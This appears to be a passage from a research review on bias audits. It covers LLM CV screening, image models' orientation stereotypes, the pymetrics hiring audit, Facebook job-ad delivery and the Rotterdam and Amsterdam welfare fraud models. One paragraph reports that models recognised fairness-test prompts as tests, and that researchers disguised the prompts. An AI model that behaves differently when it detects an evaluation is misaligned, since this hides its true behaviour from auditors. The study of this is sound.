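The form of the question can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao also showed models two versions of a CV, one with the additional details and one without, and asked which candidate was better. When the models could not declare a tie, they mostly picked whichever CV came first, and one comparison with Anglo candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have seen as severe disparate impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity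 disappeared.

An employer with one vacancy also has to choose, so a preference for the first candidate can still matter. If the order is random, this preference doesn't harm any group on average. But if the firm lists applicants alphabetically, the preference could favour groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

The strength of the candidates also affects the result. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a gap in selection rates. Tan and colleagues avoided this by giving their candidates small weaknesses. Suppose ten applicants each score 90, and one gains 0.1 points for a hobby. An employer who interviews everyone above 80 will interview all ten, but one who interviews only the top scorer will always pick the applicant with the hobby.

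*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows that such details of the setting can matter even for models that seem fair in simple tests. Adding company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked, but altering the models' internal representations of race and gender usually brought the differences below 1%. Gao and colleagues used real postings but gave the models only basic details about each job, so the small gaps they found may not stay small in a more selective or detailed process.

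A model's output may also change when the prompt is recognisable as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that all five models ranked four applications as tied whenever only the names differed. When the researchers asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But the models also gave ties every time only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show a hidden racial preference. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications and gave each race an equal share of strong and weak applications. The models then called it a fairness test in only 2% of open answers, and the rankings still showed no clear racial effect.

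Matching applications carefully matters as much as disguise. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, rewording the instructions changed Black applicants' ratings by 0.01 points. One of their checks had initially suggested a drop of 0.32 points because the two groups had received different applications.

These findings don't fully explain why dialect has consistent effects while names often have none. Developers may have trained models to ignore names, which are an obvious sign of race, without doing the same for dialect. But the dialect experiments also used short texts with little information about the writers' qualifications. A fairer comparison would put both cues into complete applications, for example by pairing each CV with a covering letter in one dialect or the other. Even then, an employer could reasonably care about standard English in a job that involves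 formal writing.

### From a photograph to a description

A model that writes a description can introduce cues of its own. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German CVs that language models wrote for men and women. Even after the researchers anonymised the CVs and replaced gendered words, gender remained easy to predict. The neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist) consistently indicated a woman's CV. The CVs contained much weaker cues to ethnicity.

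A description of a photograph can carry information in the same way. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) prompted two image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, to edit 1,002 synthetic faces. They requested eight versions of each face, one for each combination of looking gay or straight and looking Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. The instructions ruled out flags, symbols and extra people. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces, and refused more often when prompted to make someone look gay.

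The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the edited images apart:

| Images compared | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gay and straight versions | 83% to 84% | 87% to 88% |
| Two sets of gay versions | 50% to 53% | 50% to 52% |
| Two sets of straight versions | 50% to 52% | 51% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the image models changed faces consistently when asked for one orientation or the other. The difference remained when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, with 85% accuracy. Expression explained some of the difference, because the mouths in the gay versions were wider and more open. Accuracy fell to 72% among faces with more neutral expressions. These results show what the models draw when asked for a gay face, but they aren't evidence of how real gay people look.

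Both companies' models consistently refused to answer when asked directly whether the person in a photograph was gay or straight, and refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But they readily wrote character sketches from the edited pictures, without being told how they had been edited. Among 28,472 sketches, those based on gay versions more often mentioned work in fashion and theatre, while those based on straight versions more often mentioned contact sports and, for women, more often described nurses. The models also chose surnames that matched the requested race, such as Chen or Ramirez, which added the kind of clue that anonymisation normally removes from a CV.

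Datta and colleagues asked for a fictional character with a profession and hobbies, which encouraged the models to invent details. A request for a plain caption might produce far fewer of these. The paper reports which occupations were more common, but not how accurately someone could infer the requested orientation from a sketch. The experiment shows that a stereotype can carry over from an image to a written description, but it does not measure how strong this effect would be in an ordinary business system.

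The studio-portrait example shows what could happen if a description replaced the photograph in a later decision. Suppose a captioning model calls 80% of applicants with studio portraits "polished", and 20% of those with snapshots. The firm deletes the pictures, and a second model selects everyone described as polished:

| | Studio portraits called polished | Snapshots called polished | Selection rate |
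|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 68% |
| Group B | 120 of 150 | 70 of 350 | 38% |

The impact ratio is 0.56, compared with 0.375 when the firm selected directly by type of picture. The caption weakens the proxy because it loses some information. A description based only on a photograph cannot contain more information about the group than the photograph does. But it can make that information easier for a later model to use, and "polished" sounds much more relevant to a job than "has a studio portrait". People's notes can have the same effect, which is one concern about caseworkers' comments in welfare files.

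An auditor who tested only the second model would learn that it uses the word "polished", but not that the word came from the kind of picture. To measure the photograph's total effect, the auditor needs a new description of each edited picture, which is possible only if the firm has kept the pictures and the captioning model. Because captions can vary between runs, the auditor also needs several descriptions of each version.

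Datta and colleagues did not pass their sketches to a hiring or lending model. Such a model might ignore the stereotyped details, as most models did with the background clues in Chen and Xiao's CVs, or it might treat an invented profession as a fact about the applicant. Refusing to label someone gay would not prevent this, because the later model could respond to the profession without inferring the person's orientation.

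## Audits of hiring and job-advertising systems in use

Experiments with invented applicants can show that a model responds to a face or a dialect, but not how many real people lose a chance at a job as a result. Auditors need the decisions of a system in use to measure that, and companies rarely share them. The largest audit of this kind so far examined a hiring system that uses no photograph, name or CV.

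### Four million applications scored from games

The hiring platform pymetrics asks applicants to play up to 16 online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of randomly chosen people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. A human reviewer will probably never see the rest, 41.8% on average, because a typical position attracts about 2,400 applications.

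Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. In the pooled data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics had also found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. The picture changed when the researchers tested each position separately, with a correction for multiple tests:

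| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data to test for Black applicants. At the level of correction the researchers chose, about four of the 82 flagged positions could be false alarms. The flagged positions were popular, so 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Disparities by sex were much rarer. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact on women and one showed it on men.

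If the models had recommended Black applicants at the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

### How pooling hides the gaps

The pooled ratio stays above 0.8 partly because three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that the researchers did not flag. Spread over all their applications, the missing 11,513 recommendations lower their selection rate by only about 7 points. With a White selection rate of 58.3%, the gap has to exceed 11.7 points before the ratio falls below 0.8.

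Pooling can also hide a gap that exists at every position, if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor screens 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants for two jobs, and the impact ratio is 0.75 in both:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 300 (80%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 280 of 700 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
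| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.98 |

Most of the Black applicants want the job that is easier to get, and this nearly cancels the disadvantage they face in each job. In the pymetrics data, averaging the ratios for individual positions gives 0.84 for Black applicants, lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates but still above the threshold. Even pooling by type of occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.65 for Black applicants, though the ratio for Black applicants comes from only eight positions.

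Testing by position left out 974 positions for Black applicants, and it cannot detect a small gap that recurs across hundreds of jobs with few applicants each. An auditor therefore has reason to test both by position and on pooled data, but an official example can steer vendors towards pooling alone. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's sample calculation for audits of hiring algorithms appears to merge data across positions and even employers.

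### Why gaps appeared despite debiasing

The vendor pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before an employer uses it. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish why gaps appeared anyway, but several reasons are plausible.

A developer can check a new model only on people whose data it already has, and later applicants for a particular job may play the games differently. Corrections to medical models often failed at other hospitals for a similar reason. A model can also pass a check by chance if the sample is small. Suppose a model would recommend 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. If the developer checks it on a sample with only 100 Black people, it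 will appear to pass roughly three times in ten.

The training labels may also contribute. A pymetrics model learns what distinguishes an employer's staff from other people, rather than good staff from bad. If most of the staff come from one group that tends to play the games differently, the model can learn that group's style of play along with anything the job requires.

The models receive only gameplay data, so their recommendations could differ by race only if gameplay did. But Bommasani and colleagues did not identify which features of gameplay differ, or why. A slower measured reaction, for example, could result from a slow phone or from a real difference in a skill the job needs. They had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the scores predict performance, so they could not tell a proxy from a relevant skill. They also could not tell whether a fairer model would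 have served the employers equally well.

Race is missing for 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The missing data hide some adverse impact, and could also distort the selection rates in either direction if people who state their race perform differently from those who do not. The applicants come from many countries, so a US legal standard does not apply to all of them, and their most common city is London. The records also do not include whom employers finally hired. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

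### Repeated rejection by one vendor

The records also show that some people were rejected everywhere they applied. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each decision were independent and the rejection rate were 41.8%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so a single bad session can count against the applicant for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company.

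For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejection was no more common than if each firm had decided independently. But the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere even if every employer uses a different test. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the repeated rejection among real applicants comes from employers sharing a vendor.

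Comparisons between racial groups can miss people harmed by repeated rejection. If a model penalizes an irrelevant attribute, such as an unusual way of playing a game, and many employers buy models from the same vendor, they can keep rejecting the same people. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each of these applicants. But when the researchers limited the simulation to positions similar to those each person had applied for, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

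### What video interviews measured

Some vendors score recorded video interviews instead of games. In 2021 journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich company Retorio, which estimated applicants' Big Five personality traits from video. Wearing glasses or a headscarf changed the scores, as did having a bookshelf in the background.

The test used props to make simple counterfactual edits. It is good evidence that the software, when tested, responded to details with no bearing on personality, since sitting in front of books does not make a person more conscientious. It does not show how often such changes lose someone a job, or whether the software disadvantaged any group overall. The headscarf is the most serious of the three changes because it can reveal a person's religion.

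Retorio states that it includes only factors within the applicant's control, and that tests on FairFace, a dataset of about 100,000 people, show that it assesses applicants regardless of skin colour, gender or age. These statements could both be true without contradicting the broadcaster's results. A bookshelf is within the applicant's control, and a test that compares men with women or young people with old ones will not detect the effect of a bookshelf. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima* describes a student demonstration tool that lets visitors watch their own personality scores change with lighting, glasses or an image filter. The tool illustrates the problem but does not test any vendor's product.

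HireVue, a much larger vendor, had already stopped analysing faces. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that it did so in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. The company said that analysis of language had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had filed a complaint about the software, noted that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. The company's explanation concerns accuracy, so it does not show whether the facial scores disadvantaged anyone while they were in use.

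An interview system can still use proxies after it stops analysing faces. WNKY's *Want a job?*, a news report from the time, says that HireVue continued to score applicants' speech and choice of words after it dropped facial analysis. These can reveal where somebody grew up or which dialect they speak, and language models have repeatedly rated writers of African American English lower. Retorio says its method derives a personality profile from displayed behaviour, and it has also offered coaching for sales and service staff. A vendor's description of what it measures is only a starting point for an audit, because pymetrics measured neither faces nor speech and its recommendations still differed by race.

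### The face in a job advertisement

In job advertising, the photograph is part of the advertisement, and people who never see the advertisement may miss the chance to apply.

On Facebook, an automated auction decides which advertisement a user sees. Each one competes with a total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the system predicts from past data that users are more likely to click on pictures of people like themselves, it can show an advertisement to a skewed audience even though the employer chose a balanced one.

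An early audit, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), ran job advertisements with a White man, a White woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody in the picture. The type of job strongly affected who saw them, but the results did not settle whether the person pictured also did. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* by buying advertisements that were identical except for the picture and running them at the same time, with the same budget and target audience.

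Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers used public voter records, in which people state their own race. They uploaded a list of White voters from Florida and Black voters from North Carolina. They could then count each view Facebook reported in Florida as a view by a White person. A second copy of each advertisement used Black voters from Florida and White voters from North Carolina, so differences between the states largely cancelled out.

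The first campaign used 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, sex and race, in an advertisement for a career guide. Stock photographs also differ in clothes, lighting and expression, so a later campaign used faces from an image generator. This let the researchers change race, sex or age while keeping most of the picture the same. They then pasted synthetic faces onto backgrounds for 11 jobs, including lawyer and logger, and linked each advertisement to real vacancies.

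| Pictures | Advertisements | Rise in the Black share of the audience when the face is Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stock photographs | 200 | 18.1 points |
| Stock photographs, older users excluded | 200 | 25.3 points |
| Synthetic faces, older users excluded | 200 | 23.4 points |
| Synthetic faces in job advertisements | 88 | 10.5 points |

In the job advertisements, the effect was 14.1 points for women's faces and 7.0 for men's. One of the largest differences was for logging, where the audience was 55% Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a White man. The job also had a considerable effect on who saw the advertisements. Facebook showed those for janitors disproportionately to Black women.

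The sex of the person pictured in a job advertisement had no detectable effect on the share of women who saw it. In the campaign that used synthetic faces and advertised no job, female faces had raised that share by 13.8 percentage points, but the generator also tended to broaden the smile when it made a face female, so sex may not be the only cause. Age also affected who saw the pictures. Facebook showed stock photographs of teenage girls mostly to men, and men aged 55 and over saw far more pictures of young women than of young men.

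An employer could use this effect to reach groups that Facebook no longer lets job advertisers target directly. The effect also means that an employer who always pictures White staff reaches fewer Black candidates. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, found advertisers running many campaigns that pictured only one gender. They worry about how this combines with skewed delivery, but Kaplan and colleagues' results support that worry more for race than for gender.

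Neutral pictures do not prevent platforms from showing advertisements unequally by gender. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real jobs on Facebook with gender-neutral images and wording, and the platform still selected viewers by gender, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview with a lawyer who took the matter to the Dutch human rights institute. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined a real campaign offering resources to small-business owners and found that, in some contexts, Google showed the advertisements too often to users it had inferred to be male.

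### Meta's correction

Kaplan and colleagues ran their advertisements in spring 2022. Later that year Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed with the US Justice Department to make the delivery of housing advertisements more even, and it then extended its new system to jobs and credit voluntarily. The system adjusts bids to bring the audience closer to the mix of users who were eligible to see the advertisement. The agreement measures the remaining difference, which it calls variance, as:

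variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible views − group's share of actual views|

If the eligible views are split equally between men and women and the actual views are 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one in each pair as housing, which turns the correction on. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target mix from the corrected advertisements, which may make the correction look more precise than it is. However, simple counts of viewers also differed clearly. For a hair product, the audience was 60% to 65% Black without the correction and about 43% to 44% Black with it.

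When the researchers labelled the same advertisement as employment or credit, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. The voluntary version therefore seems much weaker than the one the agreement requires. But the researchers tested one product advertisement three times, and Meta might treat a real vacancy differently. Nobody has repeated the experiment with faces in job advertisements under the new system, so the 10.5-point effect may no longer hold on Facebook.

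Across all 36 pairs, the advertisements corrected to even out the audience also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the corrected advertisement. The formula does not measure this loss because it counts views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

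### What outside tests and inside data can each establish

An outside test can establish cause because the auditor decides what to change. It would be hard to establish cause from Facebook's internal records, since employers who picture Black workers may also advertise different jobs in different places. But outside auditors see only the cases they create. Imana and colleagues' advertisements received about 1,500 views each, so the results don't show how Meta treats an employer that buys a million views.

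This limit matters because the agreement gives large and small campaigns equal weight. For race, it requires variance of at most 10% in 81% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. Using public data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% account for 79% of all views. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected, although the researchers do not claim that it does. Only records of all campaigns could show whether this happens. Meta gives the official reviewer summaries of such records, but the reviewer runs no test advertisements to check them.

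Game-based assessments are harder to test from outside than CV screening, because an experimenter can change the name on a CV but cannot imitate how members of another race play a game without already knowing how their play differs. The experiment with invented applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6% at pymetrics, because the 7% reflects responses to names among equal applicants, while the 10.6% is a gap between real applicants who may differ in relevant ways.

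Combining the two approaches would answer more questions. Pymetrics showed that a vendor can reproduce its past decisions on request when it ran its old models on a sample of applicants. It could run them again, replacing the results of one game at a time with average values. If the racial gap at a position shrank when a particular game was replaced, auditors would need job performance records to find out whether that game measures anything the employer needs.

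## Audits of two Dutch welfare fraud models

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model to choose welfare cases for investigation. Both cities gave outsiders far more access to their models than companies usually do. Rotterdam's model used hundreds of personal details, including age and sex, while Amsterdam's used 15 features, none of them demographic. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited both models and found gaps between groups in each.

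A flag from either model led to further checks, not an automatic loss of benefits. The checks could still be intrusive. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in Rotterdam they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over in 2018. Lighthouse Reports tested the version from 2020 and 2021, which has 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions, such as whether they are a woman, and assigns each person a number. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combines all 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city treated the top 10% of scores as high risk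 and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year.

The city had already investigated all 12,707 people in the training data, and about half had broken a rule. The labels did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Someone who reads Dutch poorly may fill in a form wrongly, so a model trained on these labels can learn to treat weak Dutch as a sign of fraud.

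The model did not use ethnicity or place of birth as inputs, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language, including how well a person spoke and wrote Dutch and whether they had met the language requirement for welfare. Lighthouse Reports considers these the model's strongest proxies for ethnicity. They are imperfect proxies, and the city points out that some Rotterdam residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

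### Comments on appearance

Fifty-four of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The article gives the example of an invented single mother whose caseworker notes that her "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application".

The city converted any such comment to 1 and a blank field to 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the model. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, lists the model's variables, which include one flag for comments on a person's presentation and one for comments on their "verzorging", which here probably means grooming. The model could therefore use the fact that a caseworker had commented on someone's grooming, but not whether the person looked neat or untidy. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the algorithm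 as ranking people "based on clothing", which is a stronger claim.

Lighthouse Reports tested all 315 inputs, but its methodology gives no separate figure for the effect of the appearance comments. The closest result is for comments on attitude, which caseworkers wrote less often about people with weak Dutch. The missing comments slightly raised the score of an invented migrant worker, so a blank field can act as a proxy for language skills. Appearance comments may have worked the same way, but without a measured effect there is no basis for saying they changed who was investigated.

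In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an opinion for the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) advise against using professional appearance as a criterion. They argue that no scoring protocol can make judgements of grooming fully objective. They also exclude open comment fields, because coding a comment as yes or no loses its meaning. They reject postcodes and low literacy, but accept age, missed appointments and late paperwork under strict conditions.

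El Aazani and colleagues reject using literacy to select people for a stressful investigation, because it would direct suspicion at people of migrant origin. They see more room for using it to find people who need help with their forms, since low literacy may well predict mistakes.

### How the model became public

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting documents from governments across Europe. It contacted dozens of cities, and Rotterdam disclosed the most. The city first released its code, its own performance tests and a list of the model's variables with their relative importance. After months of negotiation, it also released the model file, which let the journalists run the model themselves.

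Rotterdam refused to share the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The source code of the charts file contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. The records did not show who had committed fraud.

### Comparing people and editing their records

Lighthouse Reports ran two tests. The first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. The second was a flip test applied to the whole dataset. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, set everyone in one to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and scored both.

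| Characteristic | Real groups | Edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Not having passed the Dutch requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a parent | Overrepresented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | Overrepresented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

The edited copies measure only the direct use of a characteristic, because every other input stays the same. Parenthood itself had a small effect, so most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from inputs associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

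Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, but women's other details lowered it by about 0.01, which hid part of the effect. When only the sex field was edited, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. If the city had neutralised that field and left the rest of the model unchanged, women would have scored about 0.01 lower than men on average. Retraining without the field could have produced a different gap, because the model might have given more weight to inputs that reveal sex.

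A flip test leaves all the proxies unchanged. There was no ethnicity field to flip, so the journalists could only edit the inputs that stand in for ethnicity. Editing only one of these understates their combined effect, because the others still contain the original information. Changing the language requirement alone made people more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged, while changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made them 2.22 times as likely. Comparing real groups captures the effect of every proxy, but also the effect of any differences that are relevant to whether people follow the rules.

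Some inputs have to change together. For example, a person recorded as having no children cannot also have two. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies and edited the linked fields together. Some edited records were still unlikely, such as those of people over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them are weak evidence about real recipients.

Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing age alone moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

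Several disadvantages together had a much larger effect. When Lighthouse Reports changed everyone's record to describe a migrant mother who was short of money and spoke little Dutch, more than 26% passed the high-risk threshold. That was over five times the share flagged when the records described a single Dutch man.

### What the Rotterdam data leave open

Lighthouse Reports could not compare the groups' error rates because the records lacked fraud labels. Some of the gaps might reflect real differences in how often people broke the rules, but they might also reflect whom the city had investigated. The training data combined random checks with anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode area. If most women in the data had come to the city's attention through tips and most men through random checks, the model could learn to associate women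 with fraud even if both sexes broke the rules equally often.

The data were also unrepresentative, since about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people checked at random. Lighthouse Reports took its high-risk threshold from these records, but other thresholds gave similar results. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the exact figures apply only to the last version, which shared 70% of its variables with the first.

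The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this means it found one and a half times as many cases, about 32 of every 100 people it flagged would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. The other 68 would have gone through an investigation that found nothing.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The city had changed the selection of variables four times, removing some proxies for ethnicity, before suspending the model in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, external auditors had already warned by then that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

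The city later gave up on a replacement as well. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, explains that the city could not rule out bias through information related to origin, such as language skills. The entry also states that the algorithm did not process age or health status. This conflicts with the internal evaluation obtained by Lighthouse Reports, which ranked age as the most important input, and with Versluis's list, which includes the number of days a person has had psychological problems.

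### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Smart Check would take over from caseworkers the job of screening new welfare applications and picking out those worth investigating. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate.

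The model is an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to show how each feature affects the score. Its 15 features include data on earlier benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and known proxies such as postal codes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

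The city consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, then dropped age and reduced the number of variables in response to the council's criticism. The council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. This method relies on the officials to report the numbers correctly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that they had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

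### One model, opposite biases

The first version of Smart Check treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality very differently, and the fairness measures disagree about which group it disadvantaged:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

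The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth shows that a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The percentages also make it possible to work out what happened to every 1,000 people in each group:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
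| Not worth investigating, left alone | 226 | 393 |

About 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants, so a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be correct. But among applicants who were not worth investigating, the model flagged 177 of 403 non-Dutch applicants (44%) and 137 of 530 Dutch applicants (26%).

These shares are far higher than the share of people caseworkers flagged in their ordinary work, which was about 7%. The table therefore shows how the measures can give conflicting results, but not how many ordinary applicants Smart Check would have flagged.

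### The measure Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. It saw an investigation without cause as a harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

The chosen measure is practical because the city can calculate it from the number of applicants and the number of investigations that found nothing. Calculating the false positive rate would require knowing the true status of every applicant the model did not flag.

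Its weakness is that it depends on how many people in each group are worth investigating. If p is that share, then:

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

If the city had reduced the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate under the labels above would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would still have been more likely to face an investigation. The two measures are nearly equal when few people in either group are worth investigating, which is closer to the situation in ordinary casework.

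### Reweighting

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. When caseworkers selected cases themselves, they had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

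Amsterdam tried to correct the gap by nationality through reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data hold 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. One set of weights that balances the groups is:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
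| Not worth investigating | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether somebody is worth investigating. A feature that was useful only because it revealed nationality no longer improves the model's predictions either. Each person's nationality is needed to train the model but not to use it.

On the earlier applications, reweighting made the wrongly flagged shares for the two nationality groups almost equal, as intended. The gap between men and women remained, since the city had not tried to correct it. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap in false discovery rates also grew. Some trade-off was likely here because reweighting gives the model no new information, but Lighthouse Reports' claim that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed is too strong as a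 general rule.

### The pilot in 2023

In the summer of 2023 Smart Check screened all incoming applications, and its flags led to real investigations. In a reversal of the earlier gaps, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed at its main task. The number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to find something as those under the caseworkers' process. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, although *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024.

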